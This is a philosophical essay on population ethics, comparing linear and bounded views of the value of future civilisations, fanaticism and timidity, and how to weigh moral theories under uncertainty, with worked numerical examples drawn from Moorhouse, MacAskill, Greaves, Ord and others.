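They also set aside unbounded views with diminishing returns, which they think share the problems of linear and bounded views. But some of these views give fairly high scores to futures that use only a small fraction of the stars. Suppose that value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars in good use, and that the affectable universe has 10²² stars (Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure, which is higher than Bostrom's). A perfect society around one star scores only about 0.014, but one that fills the Milky Way's roughly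 10¹¹ stars scores about 0.5, even though it leaves billions of galaxies empty.

### Why people want a ceiling

On a linear view, even a common-sense utopia that makes perfect use of its star has only about 10⁻²² of the value of the best future. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is therefore about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guarantee of that utopia. A person with a linear view can consistently refuse such gambles, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say it seems wrong even to rank the gamble so highly. Philosophers call this kind of ranking fanatical.

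Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous value. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

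There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept every swap in the series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. On this view, for any sure prize and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better. The second is to reject at least one swap, which they call timidity. On this view, a slight fall in the probability of a prize sometimes outweighs any increase in its size. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that every ticket could be better than the one before even though the last is not better than the first.

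For someone who ranks gambles by expected value, whether a view is reckless or timid depends on whether it puts an upper limit on value. If there is no limit, some outcome is two trillion times as good as common-sense utopia, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has twice the utopia's expected value. If there is a limit and the utopia already reaches 80% of it, no outcome is good enough to justify giving up the utopia for a less than 80% chance of getting it. The main attraction of bounded views is this verdict, which is close to what most people would say about the original gamble.

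### A ceiling on the value of the universe

The most natural bounded view caps the total value of everything that exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, in practice, this view ranks human futures much as a linear view does. On leading theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can therefore change the total value by only a tiny proportion, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range.

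For example, let one unit be the amount of good in common-sense utopia, and let a universe with *x* units have the value *x*/(1 + *x*), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. In an otherwise empty universe, the first unit achieves half of all possible value. But suppose other civilisations have already produced 10³⁰ units and humanity can add at most 10²². Adding half of those 10²² units then achieves almost exactly half of the value humanity could add, and adding a single unit achieves only about one part in 10²² of it, so common-sense utopia is as far from the best as it is on a linear view.

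But the argument doesn't work for every curve. Take

*f*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˣ,

which also rises towards 1. If other civilisations have produced *x* units and humanity adds *g*, the value rises by e⁻ˣ × (1 − e⁻ᵍ). The distant civilisations shrink everything humanity can do by the same factor, e⁻ˣ, and this factor cancels when we rescale so that the best feasible future is worth 1. Common-sense utopia still scores 0.63. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion holds if the curve straightens out as the total grows, as *x*/(1 + *x*) does, or if it bends only over amounts much larger than humanity could add.

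This exception may not appeal to many people who want a ceiling. If humanity added ten more units of bad than good, the same formula would give a loss about 22,000 times as large as humanity's greatest possible gain. A 1-in-20,000 risk of such a future would then be enough to make extinction better than taking that risk, however good the future would otherwise be.

Beckstead and Thomas raise another problem for ceilings of this kind: they can make the importance of what we do depend on places we will never affect. If the value of the universe is already close to the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that excellent lives in remote galaxies long ago could make poverty on Earth trivial.

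The exponential curve avoids the problem in this simple form, because the distant lives shrink the value of all our options equally, but it still faces a subtler form. Suppose a distant galaxy has probability *p* of containing 40 units of good, whatever humanity does, and is otherwise empty. One project would create 40 trillion units here if the galaxy contains the 40 units. Another would create 40 units here in a case where the galaxy is empty, and that case has a probability ten trillion times smaller than *p*. The large project raises expected value by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ × *p* and the small one by about 10⁻¹³ × *p*. The curve therefore favors the small project, although it offers far less good with a far lower probability.

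### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone who wants to ignore distant galaxies can instead put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to one of many bubbles rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what happens inside that domain matters, however much happens elsewhere. The ceiling also has to be low, because if even 10²² well-used stars come nowhere near it, the view is again close to linear.

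The main objection concerns stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It would be strange for someone who only wants the world to be good to choose the dominated option. But Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make will sometimes choose it. A low ceiling on that difference is a form of risk aversion.

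Suppose that other civilisations have produced either two units of good or none, and that each is equally likely. Humanity chooses between two plans:

| Plan | If others produced 2 | If others produced 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | adds 2 (total 4) | adds 2 (total 2) |
| Uneven | adds 0 (total 2) | adds 4.1 (total 4.1) |

Each plan has a 50% chance of producing a total of 2 units. Otherwise, the total is 4 with the steady plan and 4.1 with the uneven one, so the uneven plan dominates. Yet if we apply *f* to the difference humanity makes, the steady plan is worth 0.86 and the uneven plan only 0.49.

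Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can lead to collective defeat. Suppose two civilisations can each add one unit safely or try a risky project. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed, and it would add 2.2 units. On a difference-making view that uses *f*, each civilisation rates its safe project at 0.63 and its risky one at 0.44. Both therefore choose the safe project and produce two units in total, although they would have been certain to produce 2.2 if both had chosen the risky one.

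These problems are serious if a difference-making view is meant to describe how good the universe is. They matter less if it is meant to describe what humanity is responsible for, but then its proponents can no longer say they are simply trying to make things go as well as possible.

### Goods and bads, together or apart

A low ceiling on the difference humanity makes still doesn't settle whether a view is easygoing, because most futures contain both goods (such as flourishing lives) and bads (such as lives of suffering). On a joint view, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to the result. On a separate view, we apply the curve to each total and then combine them. If bads count as much as goods, so that *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*), a future with *g* units of good and *b* units of bad has the value

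- *f*(*g* − *b*) on the joint view,
- *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*) on the separate view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future that has ten units of good and one of bad to one that has five units of good and none of bad. The comparison uses *f*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˣ.

| Future | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | *f*(9) = 0.9999 | *f*(10) − *f*(1) = 0.37 |
| 5 goods, no bads | *f*(5) = 0.993 | *f*(5) = 0.993 |

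On the joint view, the unit of bad cancels the tenth unit of good, which was adding almost nothing, while on the separate view it counts at full weight because it is the first unit of bad. The joint view therefore gives a mixed future a higher score than the separate view does whenever the curve flattens in both directions and there is more good than bad.

### How a trace of bads can ruin a future

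Separate aggregation seems more natural to Moorhouse and MacAskill, but they point out that it makes large futures extremely sensitive to bads. Suppose that common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system, gets halfway to the ceiling. If a civilisation has settled all 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, that is a whole star system's worth, which is enough to get halfway to the floor. Even if the goods reach the ceiling, the total is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the future is not mostly great. The same share of today's global wealth (about $400 trillion) would be four millionths of a cent.

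The same effect appears if a civilisation keeps the proportion of bads constant as it grows. In the table, each star system contains as much good as common-sense utopia and 1% as much bad. The value of *n* star systems' worth of good is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the curve for bads is the mirror image of this one.

| Star systems settled | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
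| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

On the separate view, growth makes a civilisation better up to about seven star systems. Further growth makes it worse, because the goods are close to their ceiling while the bads continue to add up. By a thousand systems, the civilisation is barely better than extinction, although each part is as pleasant as before. A small civilisation with few bads would do well, so the view is fussy mainly about large futures. If most surviving civilisations stayed near their home star, the view might even be easygoing.

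People who hold the separate view also have to choose what counts as one bad before they can say how good any large future is. OscarD, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, found separate aggregation implausible because it is unclear whether to add up moments, lives or galaxies. Suppose everyone in a vast civilisation has a wonderful life with a few painful days. If we count moments, there are enormous numbers of bads and the future is nearly worthless, but if we count whole lives, there are no bads and it is nearly perfect.

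So far we have assumed that bads have a floor that mirrors the ceiling on goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this floor exists, because making a terrible world bigger can always make it twice as bad. If each star system's worth of bads subtracted 0.5, with no floor, the civilisation in the table would be worse than extinction once it had settled more than 200 systems.

A floor also leads to odd choices in worlds that are already terrible. On a separate view, a world close to the floor can hardly get worse, so it would be worth adding any amount of suffering to gain a little good. On a joint view, a world with 100 more units of bad than good has a value of almost −1. An even gamble between cancelling those 100 units and adding a trillion trillion more units of bad has a value of about −0.5, so it would be better to take the gamble.

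### The tipping problem

Joint views with a low ceiling are the only clearly easygoing branch of the classification. On these views, a future can contain a great deal of suffering and still be mostly great, as long as there is enough good to outweigh it. But the value of a huge future then depends on a very small difference between its goods and bads. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancel out a million galaxies of bads, the total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes the future mostly great, although nothing has changed for anyone in the two million galaxies. Adding one star system of misery instead puts the future as far below zero as the utopia would have put it above.

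The larger problem concerns futures with more bads than goods. If there is no lower limit on value, and a star system of bads subtracts 0.5, then 10²² star systems of bads have a value of −5 × 10²¹. A one-in-10²¹ chance of that future outweighs a near-certainty of the best one, so someone who adopts a joint view because it is easygoing about good futures may find that it usually favours extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that human survival might still be better if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and were more likely than us to do something terrible with it.

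OscarD proposed avoiding tipping by multiplying the average welfare of everyone who exists by a function of population size that levels off. In the two-million-galaxy case, adding one utopia barely matters because it raises the average by only about 10⁻¹⁸. Under this view, a future can also have flaws and still be close to the best. If one person in a hundred has a life as bad as the others' lives are good, the average is 98% of what it could be, and a large future with that average scores about 0.98.

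MacAskill replied that this is the simplest of the variable-value views, and that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed such a view. He agreed that it avoids tipping but listed three difficulties. It has to be a difference-making view. Otherwise, in a universe full of other civilisations, adding people shifts the overall average roughly in proportion to how many we add, which makes value linear again. It also violates separability, so the value of creating a person depends on who else exists. And since OscarD wanted bad futures to become worse without limit, near-term extinction would probably have a very high expected value. OscarD accepted these points and said he leaned towards the total view anyway.

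### What else a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas describe problems with every timid view. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can change it so that, if the right ticket comes up, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks much better. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one fewer life in the 1% case. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If value has a low enough ceiling, this is no better than the original raffle, so at least one of the thousand changes was not an improvement.

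Ceilings can also make people extremely cautious. A coin toss might give ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close to the ceiling, extending the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years would not be worth one more second of misery on tails.

Ceilings on value also fail to rule out some long shots, although ruling them out was the reason for wanting ceilings. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia with a well-documented and happy history, whose historians can't be quite certain that nobody forged the records to hide a terrible past. Suppose the history contains 30 units of good if the records are true and none on balance if they are false, and the value of x units is 1 − e⁻ˣ. A project that adds one unit if the records are true raises the value by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, while one that adds a thousandth of a unit if they are false raises it by about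 0.001. Even if the chance of forgery is one in a billion, the second project is about 17 times as good in expectation.

Views without a ceiling on value have their own problems. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it could give, and you should be willing to trade whatever you won for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that something similar happens on every reckless view, even without expected value theory, unless one rejects the principle that an option with at least as good an outcome in every case is at least as good overall.

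They also argue that reckless people must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Wilkinson worries that heavy tails leave every real option without an expected value. He doesn't think this forces anyone to adopt a ceiling or become risk-averse, because a strong enough extension of expected value theory might still compare the options.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think easygoing views are unlikely partly because the only clear example in their classification is a narrow and implausible kind of view. The number of branches in the classification that are easygoing shows little, since a person may find one narrow view more convincing than all the others. Implausibility is a better reason, but linear views are implausible too, as the gamble with a 0.001% chance illustrates. The case against easygoing views therefore depends on whether violating stochastic dominance,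 or often favouring extinction, is worse than fanaticism. Many philosophers would say it is, but a thoughtful person could disagree.

### Views that don't fit the classification

The classification leaves out views on which some futures are incomparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the assumption that any two futures can be compared, very substantive, and say someone should investigate what happens without it. They cite the philosopher Erik Carlson, who has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow numerical measurement.

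As an example of an incomplete ranking, suppose that someone ranks one prospect above another only if a linear view and an easygoing bounded view both do. The bounded view gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, and the linear view gives it 10⁻²². This person would prefer a 90% chance of the best future to the utopia, because both views favour the gamble. If the chance is anywhere between 10⁻²² and 80%, the two options are incomparable. The utopia then has a range of values, so there is no answer to whether it is mostly great, or to whether it loses nearly all the possible value.

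People who ignore tiny probabilities also fall outside the classification, because their rankings violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Beckstead and Thomas examine a careful version, which they call tail discounting, where the most extreme outcomes serve only to break ties if their combined probability is below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.001%, someone who is otherwise a linear utilitarian can choose common-sense utopia over a 0.0009% chance of the best future, but would still give up the utopia for a 0.0011% chance. Tail discounting therefore raises the lowest chance they would accept from about 10⁻²² to about 10⁻⁵, which still leaves the utopia very far below the best future.

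In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described another kind of view, on which someone could be satisfied if their own part of the universe goes the way they want and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. They could expect almost all of the future to follow other people's values and still expect it to be great. He said that *Better Futures* makes such views look less tenable than they first appear, but that they are "not totally doomed". This view gives one region a special status, so it isn't impartial and the arguments about universal ceilings don't apply to it directly. Whether it is easygoing depends on how much counts as repugnant. If a single mistreated mind in a distant galaxy is enough to spoil the future, the view is as demanding about bads as separate aggregation is.

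### Wonderful futures with tiny scores

A different objection is that scoring futures as fractions of the best makes good futures sound worthless. Moorhouse raised it himself in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he wrote of a potential "missing mood". A future that scores 0.00001 could be far better than the present, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, even though the score suggests a barren or neutral world.

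The objection is right about the language, but changing the language doesn't change how anyone ranks gambles. If we give common-sense utopia the value 1 and the best future the value 10²², a person with a linear view will still prefer a 0.001% chance of the best future to common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that preference absurd disagrees with the linear view itself, and choosing a different unit won't settle the disagreement.

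The labels "mostly great" and "fussy" depend on the benchmark, which is the best feasible future. If physicists discovered a way to reach twice as many galaxies, the best feasible future on a linear view would become about twice as good, and every future that stayed the same would lose about half its score. A mostly great civilisation with a score of 0.6 would drop to about 0.3, although nobody in it was worse off. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, the same discovery would barely change the scores.

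The choice of extinction as the zero point also matters. OscarD noted that extinction could come after a billion pleasant years, in which case it should not count as zero. MacAskill agreed that the definition should at least have specified near-term extinction. On a linear view, the value of those years is tiny compared with what humanity could achieve. But if value has a ceiling low enough for a billion years of happy life to approach it, a civilisation that eventually died out could still have had a mostly-great future.

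## How much weight scope-sensitive views should get

Linear views make some extreme gambles look good, and a low ceiling on value causes other problems, so a thoughtful person may be unsure which kind of view is right. They still have to make choices. One simple rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view that seems most likely to be true.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that this rule can give very bad results when someone spreads their credence (degree of belief) over many theories. A person with 10% credence in their favourite theory might pick an option that they are 90% sure is much worse than another. What the rule recommends also depends on how one counts theories. If a hedonist divides hedonism into ten versions, each with its own account of pleasure, a rival theory may become their favourite.

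### Weighing views by what is at stake

The main alternative is to treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. A theory's choiceworthiness function assigns each option a number for how strongly the theory supports choosing it. The standard proposal, to which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, devote a chapter, is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. For an option A, this is

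*E*(A) = *p*₁ × *v*₁(A) + *p*₂ × *v*₂(A) + … ,

where *p*₁ is the person's credence in the first theory and *v*₁(A) is the number that this theory assigns to A. Greaves and Ord use the same formula for theories about how good outcomes are, and call the result expected moral value.

Suppose someone has 80% credence in a theory on which A is 1 unit better than B, and 20% in a theory on which B is 100 units better than A. The expected value of A minus that of B is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2, so they should choose B, even though they think A is probably better. People reason the same way under factual uncertainty when they insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

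An extreme case makes the idea more convincing. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident that nothing matters and that every option is therefore equally good. If nothing matters, they lose nothing by acting on the other 0.1% of their credence. The theory with almost all their credence then has no effect on what they should do, and this seems right.

Linear views imply that far more is at stake in decisions about the long-term future than most rival views do, so they might deserve most of the weight even if they are probably false.

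### Why the total view wins for large populations

Greaves and Ord tested this idea on theories of population ethics. They compared the total view with the average view, on which a population's value is the average lifetime wellbeing of its members. They also considered variable-value views and person-affecting views. On person-affecting views, the only people who matter morally are those who already exist or who will exist whatever we do.

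Their simplest case adds one person to an existing population. Suppose the average wellbeing is 50 and the newcomer's is 10. On the total view, the addition is worth 10, however many other people there are. On the average view, adding the newcomer to *n* people changes the value by −40/(*n* + 1). With three people, the change is −10, so someone with equal credence in the two views would be indifferent. With a million people, the change is −0.00004, so a credence of 1 in 250,000 in the total view is enough to favour the addition.

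Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals: for any credence in it above zero and any fixed way of comparing the theories' units, it determines the ranking once the population is large enough. This holds even if the total and average views measure value in different units. If we make the average view's unit a thousand times as important, a population a thousand times as large cancels the change.

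They find the same pattern for human extinction and for settling space. In both cases, as the possible population grows, the loss from a small future grows without limit on the total view, while the strength of the reasons for accepting that loss on rival theories stays bounded.

To see whether real populations are large enough, Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people per century. Everyone alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The expected gain on the total view is

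10,000 centuries × 7 billion × 1/100,000 = 700 million lives,

and the cost is equivalent to seven million lives. On a person-affecting view, only the cost counts. The total view therefore supports the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it, and a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify it. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one, even though they assume that the settlers' quality of life is only half as good as on Earth.

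Critical-level views complicate this result because they also add up value without limit, but count lives below the critical level as negative. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 20 should act as if they had 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 4. This makes little difference if future people flourish, but if vast numbers of them have mediocre lives, it could turn a large gain into a large loss.

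Even the average view may behave like a critical-level view in practice. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, this happens when there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect, such as everyone who lived in the past. As with OscarD's proposal, value then becomes roughly linear in the number of people we add, and the average wellbeing of the background population serves as the critical level.

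Greaves and Ord's argument favors total hedonism and total objective-list theory over views that put a ceiling on value. But both theories add up value without limit, so population size alone gives neither an advantage over the other. None of this shows whether the best future would be filled with hedonium or with something else.

### Asymmetric views grow just as fast

The total view will overpower a rival unless the rival opposes its choice by an amount that also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubted that any plausible theory would do so, but Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, points to asymmetric views, on which creating a miserable life is worse than creating an equally happy one is good. On a strict version, happy lives add nothing, and extinction is better than any future with some misery in it. Rozendal focuses on moderate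 versions, such as one that gives misery ten times the weight of happiness.

The moderate view and the total view disagree whenever a future contains more happiness than misery but less than ten times as much. Rozendal's example has 10²¹ happy lives and half as many miserable ones, each as far below zero as the happy lives are above it. If the happiness adds up to 1 unit, the misery adds up to 0.5. On the total view this future is worth 0.5, so it is much better than extinction, but on the moderate view it is much worse than extinction.

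Averaging the two requires a common scale. Perhaps both views agree about how bad misery is, and the asymmetric view gives happiness a tenth of the usual weight. Or perhaps they agree about how good happiness is, and the asymmetric view gives misery ten times the usual weight. With equal credence in each view, the choice decides whether the future is worth having:

| What the two views agree on | Total view | Asymmetric view | Average |
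|---|---|---|---|
| How bad misery is | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| How good happiness is | 0.5 | −4 | −1.75 |

If the two views agree about misery, a future is worth having once it contains about 1.8 times as much happiness as misery, but if they agree about happiness, it needs 5.5 times as much. Making the future larger never settles the matter, because its value grows at the same rate on both views. Rozendal's reply to Greaves and Ord is therefore a good one for any future that mixes happiness with misery, though it doesn't affect the comparison between common-sense utopia and a universe of pure hedonium.

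### The missing unit

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot supply the common scale, because it does not fix the unit of utility. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that this problem arises even in comparisons between people. Alice's choices may show that she prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as she prefers tea to water, and Bob's may show the same about beer, vodka and water. But their choices don't show whether Alice cares more about coffee than Bob does about beer.

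Greaves and Ord show how this affects moral theories. Population A has 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each, and population B has 16 people with a wellbeing of 25. B's total is higher by 200 and its average is lower by 25. With equal credence in the total and average views, the expected difference is

½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5,

in favour of B. But the average view implies the same rankings if we write its values as 50 million and 25 million, and then A wins by more than 12 million. The claim that a linear view has "astronomically more" at stake may likewise come from the way someone wrote down the numbers.

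Some philosophers conclude that no intertheoretic comparison has any meaning, which would make expected choiceworthiness useless for choosing between theories. Greaves and Ord describe three ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to find something the theories agree on, such as the value of a year of happy life for someone alive today, and use it as the shared unit. They used this method in the calculations about extinction and settling space. Another is to rescale the theories by a statistical rule, regardless of what they are about.

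On the third, every theory has an absolute scale, so two theories could rank all gambles identically and yet differ in how much they put at stake. This makes sense of comparisons but doesn't show which ones are correct. It also allows for a version of any theory on which everything matters a million times as much. Giving these inflated versions a low credence helps only if the credence falls fast enough as the stakes rise. If a version with ten times the stakes is always a tenth as likely, each version contributes as much to the expected value as the one before, and the sum does not converge.

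### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example where the choice of scale reverses the decision. A person divides their credence equally between three utilitarian views. The first is linear. The second has both a ceiling and a floor on value. The third has the same ceiling as the second but no floor, so bad futures can become worse without limit. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the illustrative values are:

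| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The person has two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

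On the linear view, the safe option is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05. On each of the other two views, it is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, so its average across the three is 0.53. The upside option is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on the first two views and 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3 on the third, so its average is about −333. By this calculation, extinction would be far better than the upside option.

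The calculation assumes that the step from extinction to the best future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. The linear view and the ceiling-only view imply the same choices whenever only bad things are involved, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. We therefore multiply all the linear view's values by 10,000, which makes its worst future also −10,000. The two views with a ceiling imply the same choices whenever only good futures are involved, so the step from extinction to the best future can stay the same size on both.

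| Scale | Option | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for the best future | Safe | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Upside | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |
| Same badness of bad things | Safe | 501 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 167 |
| | Upside | 6,000 | 0.6 | −999.3 | 1,667 |

The ranking has flipped, although the person's credences and each view's ranking of gambles haven't changed. It flips whenever we multiply the linear values by more than about 1,800.

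In each half of the table, one view almost entirely determines which option wins. On the first scale, the safe option wins if the person has more than about 0.02% credence in the ceiling-only view and divides the rest equally between the other two. Without the ceiling-only view, the upside option would win by 0.6 to 0.41. On the second scale, the upside option wins if the person has more than about 8% credence in the linear view and divides the rest between the other two.

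The second result also depends on the assumption that the linear view's worst future is only as bad as its best future is good. If pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure, the worst future could be several times as bad as the best is good. Above about 3.25 times, the upside option loses on the second scale too. So the question about units, which seems technical, depends partly on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, as Shulman assumed.

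### Range and variance

With a statistical rule, we would not need to decide which judgements the views share. One such rule, range normalisation, makes the difference in value between the worst and best futures the same on every view. Another, variance normalisation, gives every view the same variance, a measure of how widely its values are spread, over a fixed probability distribution of possible futures. To do this, we divide each view's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

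Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend the second rule as the most plausible way to give theories an "equal say". Suppose that, on some view, a few futures are extremely good or bad and the rest are much alike. Under this rule, the view does not automatically lose its influence over choices between the similar futures, but the same total spread has to cover both those choices and choices involving the extreme futures.

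The next table applies these rules to the three-view example. Extinction has value 0 throughout. The units differ from row to row, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Rule | Safe | Upside |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Equal variance, all four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Equal variance, worst future has a 0.1% chance | 0.63 | −0.09 |

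In the last row, the best future has a probability of 20%, the utopia 40% and extinction 39.9%. Making the worst future rare lowers the ceiling-only view's standard deviation from about 4,300 to about 316, so a 10% risk of that future becomes much more serious on the common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill, using their own assumptions, find that the safe option comes out slightly ahead of the other.

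Variance normalisation therefore replaces the dispute about the unit with one about the probability distribution. Rozendal doubts that anyone could choose that distribution without being arbitrary, because we don't know the range of possible population sizes or how likely each is. Greaves and Ord similarly conclude that statistical rules in general make overpowering harder, but that it can still happen, depending on the details.

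Moorhouse and MacAskill also object to range normalisation and to any rule that fixes the distance between extinction and the best or worst future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times as large as people had thought. If the best future must still have a value of 1, then on a linear view this discovery cut the value of a project of known size, such as creating a million happy lives, to less than a billionth of what it had been. On a view with a low ceiling, the project's value hardly changed. Someone who followed the rule would have had to start ignoring the linear view when judging such projects because of a discovery about distant galaxies.

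This objection is convincing when the size of a project's effects is known. It is weaker for a gamble on the best future itself, since a 1% chance of that future is worth 0.01 both before and after the discovery. Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if the fixed distribution already covers universes of every size. If people update the distribution whenever astronomers learn something, discovering that the universe is larger will again reduce the linear view's influence over small projects. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers rescaling theories separately for each possible state of the world, and notes that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

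Rules that avoid direct comparisons have another problem. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following one's favourite theory can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one finds at all credible. He extends the criticism to variance normalisation.

Following My Favourite Theory can lead someone to make choices that are worse than doing nothing according to both theories they are considering. Suppose that on Monday they slightly favour hedonism and take an action that is 1 unit good according to hedonism but 10 units bad according to objective-list theory. On Tuesday, a new argument makes them slightly favour objective-list theory, and they take an action that is 1 unit good according to that theory but 10 units bad according to hedonism. Together, the two actions are 9 units bad according to each theory.

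Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the most plausible statistical rule and the most plausible direct comparison both imply a larger difference in value between extinction and the best future on the linear view than on bounded views. Linear views would then matter most in choices between futures that are all better than extinction. In choices that involve much worse futures, the result depends on the method.

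### When a view barely distinguishes ordinary futures

A hedonist who hopes for hedonium thinks the difference between common-sense utopia and a world half as good is tiny compared with the value of the best future. So it may seem that this view should give way to others whenever hedonium is not at stake, since the hedonist would give up almost nothing and someone with an easygoing view cares a great deal about the difference.

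Suppose the choice is between common-sense utopia and a more populous society of 150 billion people who are equally happy but much less free. If the best future is worth 1 on both views, the utopia is worth 0.0001 on the hedonistic view and the larger society is worth 50% more, a gain of 0.00005. On the easygoing view, the utopia is worth 0.8 and the larger society only 0.5, a loss of 0.3. A person with equal credence in the two views should therefore choose the utopia, and so should a person with 99.9% credence in hedonism.

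If we multiply the hedonistic values by 10,000, as in the three-view example, the gain becomes 0.5, which exceeds the loss, so the person should choose the larger society. On this scale, the utopia is worth 1 on the hedonistic view and 0.8 on the easygoing view, so the two views roughly agree about how good an ordinary happy society is, though they differ about how much better things could get.

If told that they should defer, the hedonist can therefore reasonably reply that fifty billion happy lives are as important to them as to anyone else, and that the possibility of something far better doesn't make those lives matter less. The case for deferring depends on the assumption that the best future is equally important on both views, and the objection from the larger universe counts against that assumption.

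Even if the hedonist should defer, the deference has limits. If the utopia is worth 0.0001 times as much as the best future, raising the chance of the best future by 1 in 10,000 is as good for the hedonist as creating the utopia. Ordinary futures can differ by more than that in how likely they are to lead to hedonium later. A rule about freedom of research, or about who may settle other stars, could therefore matter enormously to the hedonist even if it barely affected the people alive at the time.

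### Low credence and high stakes

Fanaticism also arises when a person compares moral views. Suppose, using the second scale in the three-view example, that the linear view's only rival is the view with both a ceiling and a floor. The upside option is then better if the person has at least 1 in 32,000 credence in the linear view. If the best future is 10²² times as good as common-sense utopia on the linear view, instead of 10,000 times, the required credence is less than 1 in 10²². Almost anyone who follows the argument will have more credence than that.

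Greaves and Ord accept that results of this kind sometimes count against expected choiceworthiness. Someone might have a tiny credence in a theory on which setting cats on fire for fun is tremendously good. It would be absurd to let this theory guide their actions merely because it assigns enough value to the burning. The case resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an arbitrarily large reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet positive expected value.

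By contrast, they argue that an honest enquirer should probably give the total view at least 1% credence, because many people who have thought carefully about population ethics accept it and every known alternative has serious problems of its own. A 1% risk is well within the range that people insure against. Following the total view's advice about extinction would also override only mild preferences, whereas almost everyone finds burning cats repugnant.

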